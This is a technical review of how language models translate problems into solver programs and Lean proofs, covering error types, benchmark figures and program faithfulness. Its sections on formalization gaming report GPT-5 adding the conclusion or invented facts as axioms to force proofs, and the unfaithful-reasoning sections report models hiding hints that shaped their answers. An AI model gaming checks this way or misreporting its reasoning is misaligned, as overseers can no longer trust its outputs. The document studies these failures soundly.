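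| Unstated fact added | Each parcel goes by van or by train. | (van or train) and not both | van or train | over-constrained |
| Implicit constraint omitted | The only van leaves at 9 or at 10. | nine or ten | (nine or ten) and not both | under-constrained |

The reversed implication lets a fragile parcel go by train and keeps a sturdy one off the van. The mistake is easy to make because English can express either direction with almost the same words. "A parcel goes by van if it is fragile" means fragile → van, but "a parcel goes by van only if it is fragile" means van → fragile.

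A dropped condition can make a program stricter or looser, depending on where it was. If a depot requires a form for heavy parcels going abroad, a program that omits "going abroad" wrongly rejects heavy domestic parcels without a form. If the language model leaves out the whole rule, the program wrongly accepts heavy parcels going abroad without one.

The last two rows both depend on how "or" is read. A parcel might go part of the way by van and the rest by train, so "not both" adds a fact that isn't in the text. The depot's only van can't leave twice within an hour if each trip takes the whole day, so in that case the program needs "not both" even though the text doesn't state it. The two sentences have the same grammar, so someone checking the program has to know how the depot works to tell which reading is right.

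When an optimisation program omits an implicit constraint, the solver often exploits the omission immediately. Suppose a traveller needs a hotel and wants to spend as little as possible. If the program only limits the traveller to at most one hotel, the cheapest plan is to book none. In their prompts for problems with hard constraints, Goel and colleagues warn the language model that an upper bound alone does not enforce a required choice.

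When a logic question asks whether a claim follows from the rules, the two faults have different symptoms. Over-constrained rules let the solver prove claims that don't follow from the real rules. With the faulty rule about forms, for example, it can prove that a heavy domestic parcel needs one, although the real rule doesn't settle the matter. Under-constrained rules can leave the solver unable to prove a true claim. If the program states only that at least one parcel has a label, the solver can't prove that any particular parcel has one, so it reports a true claim as unproven.

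Contradictory rules are worse still, because in standard logic every claim follows from a contradiction. A system that checks only whether the rules prove a claim will then answer yes to any claim. If it also checks whether they prove the claim's negation, it can detect the contradiction, because the rules will prove both.

### Missing and misstated constraints

Reviewers would know where to look first if they knew whether language models more often omit constraints or write them incorrectly. Goel and colleagues tried to infer this from the answers to 435 problems with only hard constraints. When Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote solver code directly, 47 of its wrong answers were better than the reference optimum and 22 were worse. For their own system, 43 were better and 17 were worse. For each method, the solver reported at most three programs as having no solution or no finite optimum. They concluded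 that language models usually fail by omitting a constraint.

The counts suggest that illegal solutions are more common than missed optima, and that the solver rarely signals a problem. They do not show that constraints were missing, since a reversed constraint or a mistake in the goal can have the same effect. The imbalance also appeared when the language model worked out the answers itself without a solver, with 71 wrong answers better than the reference and 31 worse.

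Amonkar and colleagues looked inside the programs. They gave six language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 100 problems from each of four groups: calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or for the solver Z3. A program had four possible outcomes:

- **Error:** the program did not run.
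- **No plan:** it ran but found no solution.
- **Wrong plan:** it returned a plan that broke a constraint or, in the puzzles, differed from the reference answer.
- **Correct plan:** it returned a valid answer.

After an error or a "no plan" result, the language model could revise its program up to five times. In a closer study of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on trip and meeting planning, revision removed most errors and many false "no plan" results. Wrong plans remained because nothing in the output prompted a revision.

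Amonkar and colleagues read 80 programs that had run but returned no plan or a wrong one, and sorted the faults into missing constraints, wrongly stated constraints, and mistakes in defining or calling the solver. They took five programs from each combination of the four groups of problems, the two kinds of program and two language models, Qwen3 and GPT-5. Wrongly stated constraints made up most of the faults overall and 95 per cent of Qwen3's. In one calendar problem, the language model entered a start time as an end time. The paper's introduction and conclusion emphasise missing constraints and faulty logic, although missing constraints were much less common than wrongly stated ones in the hand count.

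This count is better evidence about causes than Goel and colleagues' inference, because it comes from reading the programs. But the sample is small and comes from two older models, and scheduling problems contain many times and durations that a model can copy wrongly. A problem with fewer numbers and more unstated assumptions might produce more omissions. A reviewer has to match each requirement in the text to a line of the program, and also check the numbers in that line and the direction of its comparison.

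Longer problems give the language model more chances to make such a mistake. Amonkar and colleagues excluded calendar scheduling as too easy, then compared the fifth of problems with the most constraints to the fifth with the fewest. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem group, accuracy on the problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the problems with the fewest, even with revision. Part of the drop may come simply from having more constraints to get right. If a language model states each constraint correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get every constraint right in 67 per cent of programs with 20 constraints, but in only 45 per cent of programs with 40.

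Language models sometimes have more trouble writing working code than stating the constraints. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested three language models on six factory and warehouse problems and found that they could formulate most of the problems but had trouble turning the formulations into working code. Only 14.8 per cent of scripts ran correctly when a language model wrote them in a single call. The share rose to 59.3 per cent when several agents divided the work and could look up the solver's documentation. A language model can learn from the documentation which functions exist, but it still needs another source for a particular factory's requirements.

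### Misunderstanding the text and misstating it

A language model can write the workshop's ratio backwards for two reasons. It may misread which product the workshop needs more of, or it may read this correctly but put the wrong variable first. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction for translations of mathematics into Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. They had two Lean experts annotate 100 model-written statements.

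The experts identified six common types of error, which Wu and colleagues put into two groups. The first group covers misunderstandings of the text:

- getting the meaning of the problem wrong
- leaving out or wrongly adding a mathematical object, such as the constant in an indefinite integral
- leaving out or wrongly adding a condition or conclusion

The second group covers mistakes in expressing something the model had understood:

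- choosing the wrong Lean object for a mathematical one
- getting the logical structure wrong, for example by stating only one direction of an "if and only if"
- leaving a variable's type undeclared or using the wrong type

One of their examples contains both kinds. Victoria needs at least 550 doughnuts, which come only in twelves at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to state in Lean that the least she can pay is $344.54. If n is the number of boxes, the conditions and the cost should be:

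```
12 * n ≥ 550    and    cost = n * 7.49                # right:  n = 46,  cost 344.54
12 ∣ n    and    n ≥ 550    and    cost = n * 7.49    # faulty: n = 552, cost 4134.48
```

The second line condenses the output of Kimina-Autoformalizer, a language model trained for such translations. The vertical bar means "divides", so n now counts single doughnuts, but the cost is still n times the price of a dozen, and Victoria would pay for 552 dozen. Wu and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding of "dozen". The model also failed to declare the cost as a real number, which caused a type error.

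Lean reports the type error but can't detect the misunderstanding. It also misses some errors in the second group. For example, a statement with only one direction of an "if and only if" is valid Lean and can even have a valid proof, but it is weaker than the claim in the text.

The boundary between the groups is partly a matter of judgement, because the experts could see only what a model wrote, and either cause can produce the same faulty line. The scheme counts a missing condition as a misunderstanding, for example, though a model might understand the condition and still omit it. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify about 10,000 statements, which gives a larger sample but relies on a language model to make the same uncertain judgement.

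The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error call for different remedies. A model that doesn't know Lean needs more examples of Lean, whereas a model that misreads problems needs practice in working out what they mean. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller model on both kinds of material and then left out one at a time. They measured how often Lean could prove the model's statement equivalent to a reference statement:

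| Training material | ProverBench, 1 attempt | ProverBench, best of 16 | CombiBench, 1 attempt | CombiBench, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 25.1% | 37.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| Without Lean knowledge | 24.5% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| Without reasoning about the problem | 21.8% | 25.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

With 16 attempts, leaving out the reasoning material lowered scores far more than leaving out the Lean knowledge on both test sets. With a single attempt, reasoning still mattered more on ProverBench, but on CombiBench, a set of 100 counting and arrangement problems, only leaving out the Lean knowledge lowered the score. The differences on CombiBench are small, and the model rarely solved those problems, whichever training it received.

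## Choosing the target language and dividing the work

Before the language model writes any code, a developer chooses the target language for the program. The developer also decides whether the model should translate and solve the problem in a single pass or finish the translation before starting on the solution.

### Three ways to write the same problem

The furniture workshop's problem took five lines of MiniZinc. In ordinary Python, without a solver, it could look like this:

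```python
best = max((50 * t + 20 * c, t, c)
           for t in range(25) for c in range(49)
           if 4 * t + 2 * c <= 96 and c >= 2 * t)
```

The program tries every combination of tables and chairs and keeps the most profitable legal one, which is again 12 tables and 24 chairs. Here the language model has to choose a search method as well as state the conditions. Trying every combination works for two products, but it would take far too long for a delivery firm with hundreds of customers.

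With OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library, the program is still in Python but leaves the search to the CP-SAT solver:

```python
m = cp_model.CpModel()
t = m.NewIntVar(0, 24, "tables")
c = m.NewIntVar(0, 48, "chairs")
m.Add(4 * t + 2 * c <= 96)
m.Add(c >= 2 * t)
m.Maximize(50 * t + 20 * c)
```

MiniZinc can also pass its problems to CP-SAT, so a developer can change the language and keep the solver. *Text2Model* (2026) argues for MiniZinc because the same program works with many solvers and the problem description and data are kept in separate files. MiniZinc also has ready-made constraints for common patterns, which *CP-SynC* (2026) calls high-level primitives. For example, `all_different` forces a list of variables to take different values. *Text2Model* hypothesizes that these constraints suit language models because one line of code can then stand for one sentence of the problem. One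 objection to using MiniZinc is that language models have seen far more Python.

### Right answers, wrong answers and no answers

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* compares the three options on a test set called CP-SynC-XL. It has 100 combinatorial problems, of which 58 ask for any valid arrangement and 42 for the best one. Each problem comes in many versions with different data, called instances, and there are 4,577 in all. The published results cover only the 2,565 instances that the researchers' reference solver could settle within 256 seconds, so they leave out the hardest ones.

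For each problem, a language model wrote one program that had to handle every instance. The system ran the program on a small instance and then on a harder one. If either run failed, it sent the error back to the model, up to four times. These trial runs did not test whether the answers were right. The finished program had 256 seconds for each instance, and a separate checker evaluated its output.

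The evaluation covered three models. The return rate is the share of instances for which the program gave an answer in the required form, and conditional accuracy is the share of those answers that were correct. Multiplying the two gives overall accuracy.

| Model | Target language | Return rate | Conditional accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 78.1% | 81.2% | 63.4% |
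| | Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| | MiniZinc | 56.5% | 92.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 70.8% | 85.6% | 60.6% |
| | Python with OR-Tools | 81.6% | 87.8% | 71.6% |
| | MiniZinc | 58.8% | 92.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 47.8% | 60.9% | 29.1% |
| | Python with OR-Tools | 52.3% | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| | MiniZinc | 33.8% | 88.8% | 30.0% |

All three models got the most right answers with Python and OR-Tools, but the answers their MiniZinc programs returned were the least often wrong. Out of 1,000 instances, GPT-5.3-Codex's OR-Tools programs would solve 702, get 84 wrong and return no answer for 214. Its MiniZinc programs would solve 522, get 43 wrong and return no answer for 435.

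The two rankings differ because an error can lead to either a wrong answer or no answer. A plain Python program can return whatever its author programmed it to return. CP-SAT is sound, so it returns no answer if it can't satisfy the program's constraints in time. MiniZinc also checks that the program is well formed and that its types match before the solver starts. Each of these steps means that some errors that would have produced a wrong answer produce no answer instead.

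A weaker solver can't explain MiniZinc's missing answers, because CP-SAT ran both kinds of program. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* attributes them to the models' poorer command of the language. Most missing answers in the experiment were timeouts, so part of the problem may be that the models write MiniZinc constraints that are valid but slow to solve. Some MiniZinc programs didn't compile.

MiniZinc's lead in conditional accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. Its programs answered fewer instances, and if those were the easier ones, any language would have done well on them. Comparing the languages only on instances that all of them answered would settle this. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of GPT-5.3-Codex's returned MiniZinc answers were wrong. The figure is 12.5 per cent in an appendix, but the main results imply 7.6 per cent. The higher figure would put MiniZinc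 slightly behind OR-Tools for that model.

If we take the main results at face value, the choice of target language depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −*k*. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the average value per instance is then 0.702 − 0.084*k* with OR-Tools and 0.522 − 0.043*k* with MiniZinc, so MiniZinc is better only if *k* is above about 4.4. For the other two models the threshold is about 3. Plain Python is worse than OR-Tools however harmful a wrong answer is, because it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones with every model, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference in wrong answers was tiny.

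### Faulty searches and misread problems

If the plain Python program for the workshop had `range(12)` instead of `range(25)`, it would never try 12 tables. It would return 11 tables and 26 chairs, a legal plan that earns 1,070 instead of 1,080. The conditions would be right but the search would be faulty, and using a solver would avoid that error.

The language models' programs contained worse faults. One task was to pack a set of small squares exactly into a large one. GPT-5.3-Codex's program searched for a limited number of steps and, if it ran out, returned an answer that stacked every square in the same corner. On another problem, DeepSeek-V3.2's program fell back on listing the squares of a chessboard in order, under a comment that read "hope for the best". Both outputs had the required form, so they counted as returned answers.

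The researchers estimated how many wrong answers in plain Python came from faulty searches by checking whether the same model also failed the same problem with OR-Tools. If it did, they blamed the translation, and if it failed only in plain Python, they blamed the search. Faulty searches accounted for about 63 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The method is crude, since a model might mistranslate a problem in one attempt and not the other. Still, it suggests that OR-Tools helped mainly by taking over the search rather than by improving the translation. A developer who counts every wrong answer in plain Python as a misformalization will overestimate how often misformalization happens, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

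With OR-Tools, the models' wrong answers came mostly from 12 problems. The researchers read the programs for these problems and sorted the translation errors into four kinds:

- **Dropped conditions (38 per cent).** The description listed many conditions and the model left out one or two.
- **Output conventions (36 per cent).** The model reported its solution in a way the checker did not expect.
- **Familiar templates (16 per cent).** The model recognised a well-known problem and wrote that one instead.
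- **Misread markers (10 per cent).** The model misunderstood a special value in the data, such as a zero or −1.

GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 independently made the same mistake of applying a familiar template to a different problem. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer visits markets to collect a list of goods as cheaply as possible, and may skip markets. Both models wrote programs that forced the buyer to visit every market, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. In a route-finding problem, GPT-5.3-Codex treated a fuel cost of 0 as a marker for a missing road, when it meant that the move was free.

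Other failures involved output conventions. In a kidney exchange problem, where incompatible donor-patient pairs swap donors, all three models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself. The checker rejected this, but the description had not said how to mark unmatched pairs. Such a failure matters to a developer whose software expects a particular format, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the problem. Since these cases made up over a third of the audited failures, the models' understanding was probably better than their conditional accuracy indicates. The shares are rough because the researchers mostly assigned one main cause to each problem rather than to each answer.

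### Asking for a faster program

The researchers also ran every combination with a second prompt that asked for an efficient program as well as a correct one. It suggested standard techniques such as tighter limits on variables, symmetry breaking, and extra constraints that follow from the existing ones. None of these should change the answer if the model applies them properly. Overall accuracy changed as follows:

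| Target language | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% → 63.0% | 60.6% → 64.0% | 29.1% → 29.5% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2% → 71.1% | 71.6% → 72.2% | 43.9% → 36.5% |
| MiniZinc | 52.2% → 54.1% | 54.4% → 50.8% | 30.0% → 26.9% |

The effect on the two stronger models was small and was not always in the same direction. With OR-Tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 7.4 points, and its conditional accuracy fell from 83.9 to 67.8 per cent. In plain Python, its programs returned answers for an extra 9 per cent of instances, but nearly all of the increase came from wrong answers.

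Despite these losses, the "efficient" programs were only slightly faster, with a median gain of between 3 and 12 per cent. In plain Python and with OR-Tools, they took longer on 40 to 63 per cent of the instances that both versions solved.

Even for GPT-5.3-Codex, results on some problems changed sharply in ways the averages don't show. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest number of bus drivers' shifts that covers a timetable, and the data include a lower limit on that number. The model's first program minimised the number of shifts. When asked for speed, the model instead fixed the number at the lower limit, as if that were always achievable. The limit was too low on most instances, and the share solved fell from 75 to 8 per cent. On a puzzle about joining pairs of numbers with lines, the model expanded a 40-line MiniZinc program to 156 lines by adding constraints that were meant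 to help. The original program had solved every instance, but the longer one solved none, mostly because CP-SAT could not load it in time.

The same freedom sometimes helped. In a problem about moving a knight around a chessboard, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that built a tour using a well-known rule and then fixed the solver's variables to match, which raised the share solved from 7 to 57 per cent. Fixing the variables was safe because the tour was valid, unlike the guess about the bus shifts.

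This difference may explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 suffered most. It added symmetry-breaking constraints to 64 per cent of its OR-Tools programs, twice as often as GPT-5.3-Codex. Accuracy fell by at least 5 points in 27 per cent of the cases where it did so, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex tended to use the solver's built-in options for guiding the search, which can slow the solver down but don't rule out any solutions. These figures come from scanning the code for telltale phrases and functions, so they show which patterns accompanied the losses but may not identify the cause.

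A developer who needs speed should therefore ask for a plain, correct program first and keep it. If a faster version gives different optimal values on small instances, at least one of the two programs is wrong.

### Other languages and other models

*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) also found this gap between MiniZinc and Python. It gave seven models 164 combinatorial problems to write in MiniZinc, in OR-Tools, and in CPMpy, a Python library that has more of MiniZinc's ready-made constraints than OR-Tools does. With a single attempt and no worked examples, the best model reached 57.3 per cent in MiniZinc, about 70 per cent in CPMpy and 75.0 per cent in OR-Tools. On average, though, the models did best in CPMpy, which gives *Text2Model*'s hypothesis some support. High-level constraints do seem to help, provided that the model can write them in Python.

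The best language depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model for programming, had the top score in MiniZinc but scored only about 55.5 per cent in OR-Tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the top score in OR-Tools but did badly in MiniZinc. Adding documentation to the prompt helped most models with the Python libraries, but only two of the seven with MiniZinc.

More computation narrowed the gap between MiniZinc and CPMpy for one model. Michailidis and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten programs for each problem, take the most common answer, and then review the chosen program up to ten times. Its score rose from 37.8 to 73.2 per cent in MiniZinc and from 70.1 to 90.2 per cent in CPMpy, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 17. For Kimi K2, the gap was 17 points both before and after. These runs also supplied the data separately instead of in the prompt, so the extra computation may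 not account for the whole improvement.

Keeping the data separate also matters because a program may work only on the example in the prompt. On 23 of the problems, the researchers showed the model one instance and then ran its program on others. GPT-5.1's programs solved the instance in the prompt for 18 problems, but every instance for only 14. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that models build details of the example, such as the length of a list, into the program. A firm that tested such a program on Monday's orders could find that it fails on Tuesday's. MiniZinc's separate data files did not prevent this, but the failures on new data were more often crashes in MiniZinc, which a developer can at least see.

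Language choice also matters for logic problems. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four formal languages across seven models, most of them small. Overall accuracy, averaged over two test sets, was 65.3 per cent with the standard notation of first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". It was 60.4 per cent with the notation of NLTK, a Python toolkit; 53.9 per cent with answer set programming, which states problems as rules for a solver; and 45.8 per cent with Pyke, a system of if-then rules.

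The top two languages differ only in their notation for the same logic, and the same theorem prover handled both. The gap between them is small enough to be chance, but individual models' scores varied widely by language. Llama-8B averaged 55 per cent with NLTK's notation and 7 per cent with answer set programming. For DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to reason, answer set programming had the highest average, at 89 per cent. An average over models is therefore a poor guide for someone who will use only one. They would learn more from a trial on a few dozen problems with known answers.

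### Translating and solving in one pass

With a solver, the model translates the problem and the solver solves it, but in a proof language such as Lean 4, the model can do both. It represents the facts in the text as axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. It then states the conclusion as a theorem and writes a proof. Lean checks the proof, but not whether the axioms and theorem match the text.

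This lets the model cheat by changing the facts when it can't prove the conclusion from them. In the parcel depot, for example, a model asked to prove that a certain parcel goes by van could add "this parcel goes by van" as an axiom, and Lean would accept the proof.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that makes possible a proof that a faithful one would not have allowed. The definition concerns the result and makes no claim about the model's intentions. A mistranslation that blocks a proof is therefore an ordinary mistake and not gaming. Their list of errors has four groups:

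| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | wrong connective, negation, quantifier ("all" or "some"), direction, scope, predicate, entity or order of arguments |
| Fabrication | an axiom with no basis in the text, or the conclusion itself as an axiom |
| Omission | a missing axiom, or a missing "if" part of a rule |
| Contradiction | axioms that conflict, from which Lean can prove anything |

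GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. For each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the text. In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In the two-stage version, it first wrote the axioms and theorem with a placeholder for the proof. It then received that code and the original text in a second request, with instructions to fill in the proof without changing anything else. In both versions the model could revise code that did not compile, with up to three attempts at each stage. The researchers ran everything three times.

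| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO: code compiled | 98.2% | 81.6% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| FOLIO: accuracy if compiled | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| FOLIO: "true" or "false" answers that were right | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval: code compiled | 99.3% | 89.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Multi-LogiEval: accuracy if compiled | 72.2% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
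| Multi-LogiEval: "true" or "false" answers that were right | 98.2% | 90.9% | 96.7% | 82.8% |

### Looking for gaming in one pass

To give the models a stronger incentive, Kim and colleagues also ran each problem twice, telling the model to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in the other. The model could report failure in either run. In a further version, the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Across all the one-pass conditions, the share of code that compiled ranged from 87 to nearly 100 per cent.

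When told to prove the wrong answer, the models usually reported failure. On FOLIO, a model proved both directions of only 7 to 11 problems per condition, and most of these had faulty texts. One text stated both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Without the faulty problems, the count fell to between 0 and 4. Kim and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic gaming in one pass.

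They also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong "true" or "false" answers, and it found 95 of them faithful. But if the axioms and theorem match the text and Lean accepts the proof, the answer must follow from the text. Those 95 cases must therefore involve a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous problem or a mistake by the judge. FOLIO does contain at least one wrong reference answer, and when Kim and colleagues checked a sample of 50 cases by hand, they found that the judge had missed subtle errors in six.

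One of the errors it missed concerned "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores, noting the reinterpretation in its reasoning. The evidence is therefore stronger against frequent, blatant gaming than against small shifts of meaning. The hint about literal translation also had some effect. Of the wrong answers judged under that condition, 35 per cent had unfaithful translations, compared with 16 per cent under the other conditions, although the numbers are small (17 and 12 cases).

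### What changed with two stages

Making GPT-5 fix its axioms in a separate first stage didn't always stop it from adjusting them to suit the proof. In 107 of its 909 two-stage runs, it added axioms in the second stage, although the prompt told it not to. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases with faulty texts and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In another 17 it had added common knowledge that the text didn't state, in 13 it had added invented facts, and in 12 it had introduced a contradiction.

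GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. On most of the affected problems, it added them in some runs but not in others, and the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, against 1.31 for the rest. It did not always claim success afterwards. In at least one case, it added the conclusion as an axiom, completed the proof and still answered "uncertain".

Software can easily catch these additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. A developer can also prevent them. In the experiment, the second stage returned a complete new file, so GPT-5 was able to change the translation. The model can't do this if the system accepts only the text of the proof, checks that it declares no new axioms, and inserts it into the original file itself.

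DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms in the second stage; its errors were already in the translation. In one FOLIO problem, the text says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a linking rule: if a country won the most medals in a place where an event was held, it won the most at that event. GPT-5 translated the sentence about Tokyo faithfully, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence as if it already said "the last summer Olympics", which made it the same as the conclusion, even though it had noted in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof then took one step, the axioms stayed the same between stages, and the answer, "true", matched the reference answer. Neither the software comparison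 nor the judge detected the error.

Using two stages also made the answers less accurate and less stable. On FOLIO, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94 per cent of problems in one pass, but for only 72 per cent in two stages. The translations also varied between runs, so that "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

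Part of the loss may come from this design. The second stage could not send a bad translation back to the first, so GPT-5 had no legitimate way to repair one. A system that allowed this might recover some accuracy, but it would also let the model revise the translation until a proof succeeded, which the separation was meant to prevent. For these two models, one pass was more accurate. Two stages make added axioms visible, but someone still has to compare the first translation with the text to catch errors like the one in the Tokyo case.

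## Reading the program as a record of the reasoning

Anyone who compares a program with the problem text is treating the program as a record of how the system reached its answer. A program seems well suited to this because, unlike prose, it has an exact meaning on each line and can be run again. But people who call a program a "faithful" record may mean any of three things.

A record is faithful to the answer if the system computed the reported answer from it. It is faithful to the problem if it states the problem correctly, and faithful to the model's reasoning if it shows how the language model arrived at that formulation. Running a program and reporting its output guarantees only that the record is faithful to the answer.

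In the house problem, the faulty program applies the 150 per cent rise to the wrong base and returns 195,000. It is faithful to that answer, because the answer came from running it, but not to the problem. The corrected program returns 70,000 and is faithful to both. Neither program shows why the model chose its base for the percentage. The model may have worked out what the sentence means or reproduced the solution to a similar problem from its training data, and the code could look the same either way.

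### The case for programs

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for reading programs as records of reasoning. It starts from a definition used in interpretability research, that a faithful explanation must "accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while a plausible one only has to convince a reader. In a prose chain of thought, the model writes the steps and the answer together as text, so nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a GSM8K question with 0, a number that appears nowhere in its chain.

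In this method, the language model writes a mix of comments and code. In the comments, it breaks the question into smaller ones, notes which of these depend on others, and cites support for each. For example, in a problem where 3 cars are in a car park and 2 more arrive, the model cites the phrase "2 more cars arrive" in its comment on the number of arrivals. It answers each smaller question with code, written in Python or, for other kinds of task, in a language for logical rules or robot planning. An interpreter or planner runs the code, and the output is the answer.

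A reader can check a program by running it, which isn't possible with a prose chain. If we change the purchase price in the corrected house program from 80,000 to 90,000, the profit must change from 70,000 to 85,000. We can also stop the program before it subtracts the costs and look at the new value of the house. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems built around code, similarly argues that the software surrounding a model can do little to verify intermediate states when the reasoning is purely textual.

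Lyu and colleagues limit their guarantee, stating in a footnote that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable and calling it "still opaque" in their discussion of limitations. By their own definition, then, the program explains only part of the model's prediction. In the house problem, the difficult decision was what the 150 per cent applied to, and the model made it during the translation stage.

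The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either. The interpreter skips them, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues did not require them to agree with the code. A comment can cite the right phrase above a line that misuses it. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on puzzles about family relationships. A reader can use comments to find the relevant phrase but still has to check the code.

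Running the program also doesn't verify facts that the model supplies from memory. In one example, the model wrote down the densities of a pear and of water, and a logic program compared them to decide whether the pear would sink. The comparison is exact, but a wrong density would produce a wrong answer without any error message.

Lyu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge chains that had led to correct answers. The workers rated more than 90 per cent as fully correct for maths word problems, sports questions and robot planning, but only 66.7 per cent for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. A closer look at StrategyQA put the workers' mistaken objections at only 8.3 per cent. Because these questions have only two possible answers, a flawed chain will often end in the right one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part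 of Alexander the Great's success, although its chain included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

### How loosely a prose chain can be tied to its answer

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews several experiments that tested prose chains by interfering with them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes and found that models often gave the same answer anyway. Larger models' chains were less faithful by this test. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased prompts towards a wrong answer. The models justified that answer without mentioning the bias, and accuracy fell by about a third.

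Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, still have this problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined whether such models acknowledge a hint that determined their answer. According to Huang and Deng's review, they did so only 25 per cent of the time for some kinds of hint.

If a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is damaged, that doesn't prove the original chain was false. The model may be able to answer an easy question without the steps, or it may correct the inserted mistake. The reader can't tell from the chain which happened, but with a program they can at least change a value and see whether the output depends on it.

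### Programs that record very little

That test fails for the simplest program that solves the house problem:

```python
profit = 70000
```

The interpreter runs this line and returns 70,000, so the program is faithful in the sense that running it produces the answer. But the program records none of the reasoning, because the language model did all the reasoning and arithmetic before writing the line. The interpreter only repeats the number, so it can't correct a calculation mistake the model has already made.

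Models do write such programs. *CodeSteer* (2025), which is about guiding models between code and prose, describes generated code that often amounts to text-like scripts with the answers written in. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, tried to measure how common this is. They sorted programs into six classes. The examples below are for the smallest number divisible by both 12 and 18, except where that problem doesn't suit the class:

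| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the relevant concept | `math.lcm(12, 18)` |
| Primitive | Uses basic operations because the problem needs nothing more | The sums in the bakery program |
| From scratch | Writes out a procedure that a library already provides | Finds the greatest common divisor step by step, then divides 12 × 18 by it |
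| Brute force | Tries possible answers one by one | Tests 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Disorganized | Mixes incoherent steps, often with unused variables | Adds 12 and 18, then ignores the sum |
| No logic | Returns a result without computing it | `return 36` |

Al-Khalili and colleagues call the first three classes grounded, meaning that the program uses the relevant mathematics, and the other three ungrounded. They tested five models on the harder question types in ASDiv, a set of grade-school problems. The share of ungrounded programs was 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 per cent for StarCoder2, 26 per cent for GPT-4, 14 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B.

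For someone auditing a program, however, a brute-force program is very different from one with no logic. A brute-force program contains the condition that the answer must satisfy, so a reader can compare that condition with the text, and it may even be easier to check than a clever formula. Most of the ungrounded programs from GPT-4 and Llama used brute force (20 and 26 per cent of all their programs, respectively). StarCoder2 more often returned a bare result, in 16 per cent of its programs. The total share of ungrounded programs therefore overstates how often a program is useless as a record of the reasoning.

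Three of the models also attempted MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Programs that called a library function were half as common on this set, and brute-force and no-logic programs were twice as common. The paper's abstract describes the first change as if all grounded programs had halved, which can't be right for every model. If Qwen2.5's ungrounded share doubled from 7 to 14 per cent, its grounded share fell only from 93 to 86 per cent.

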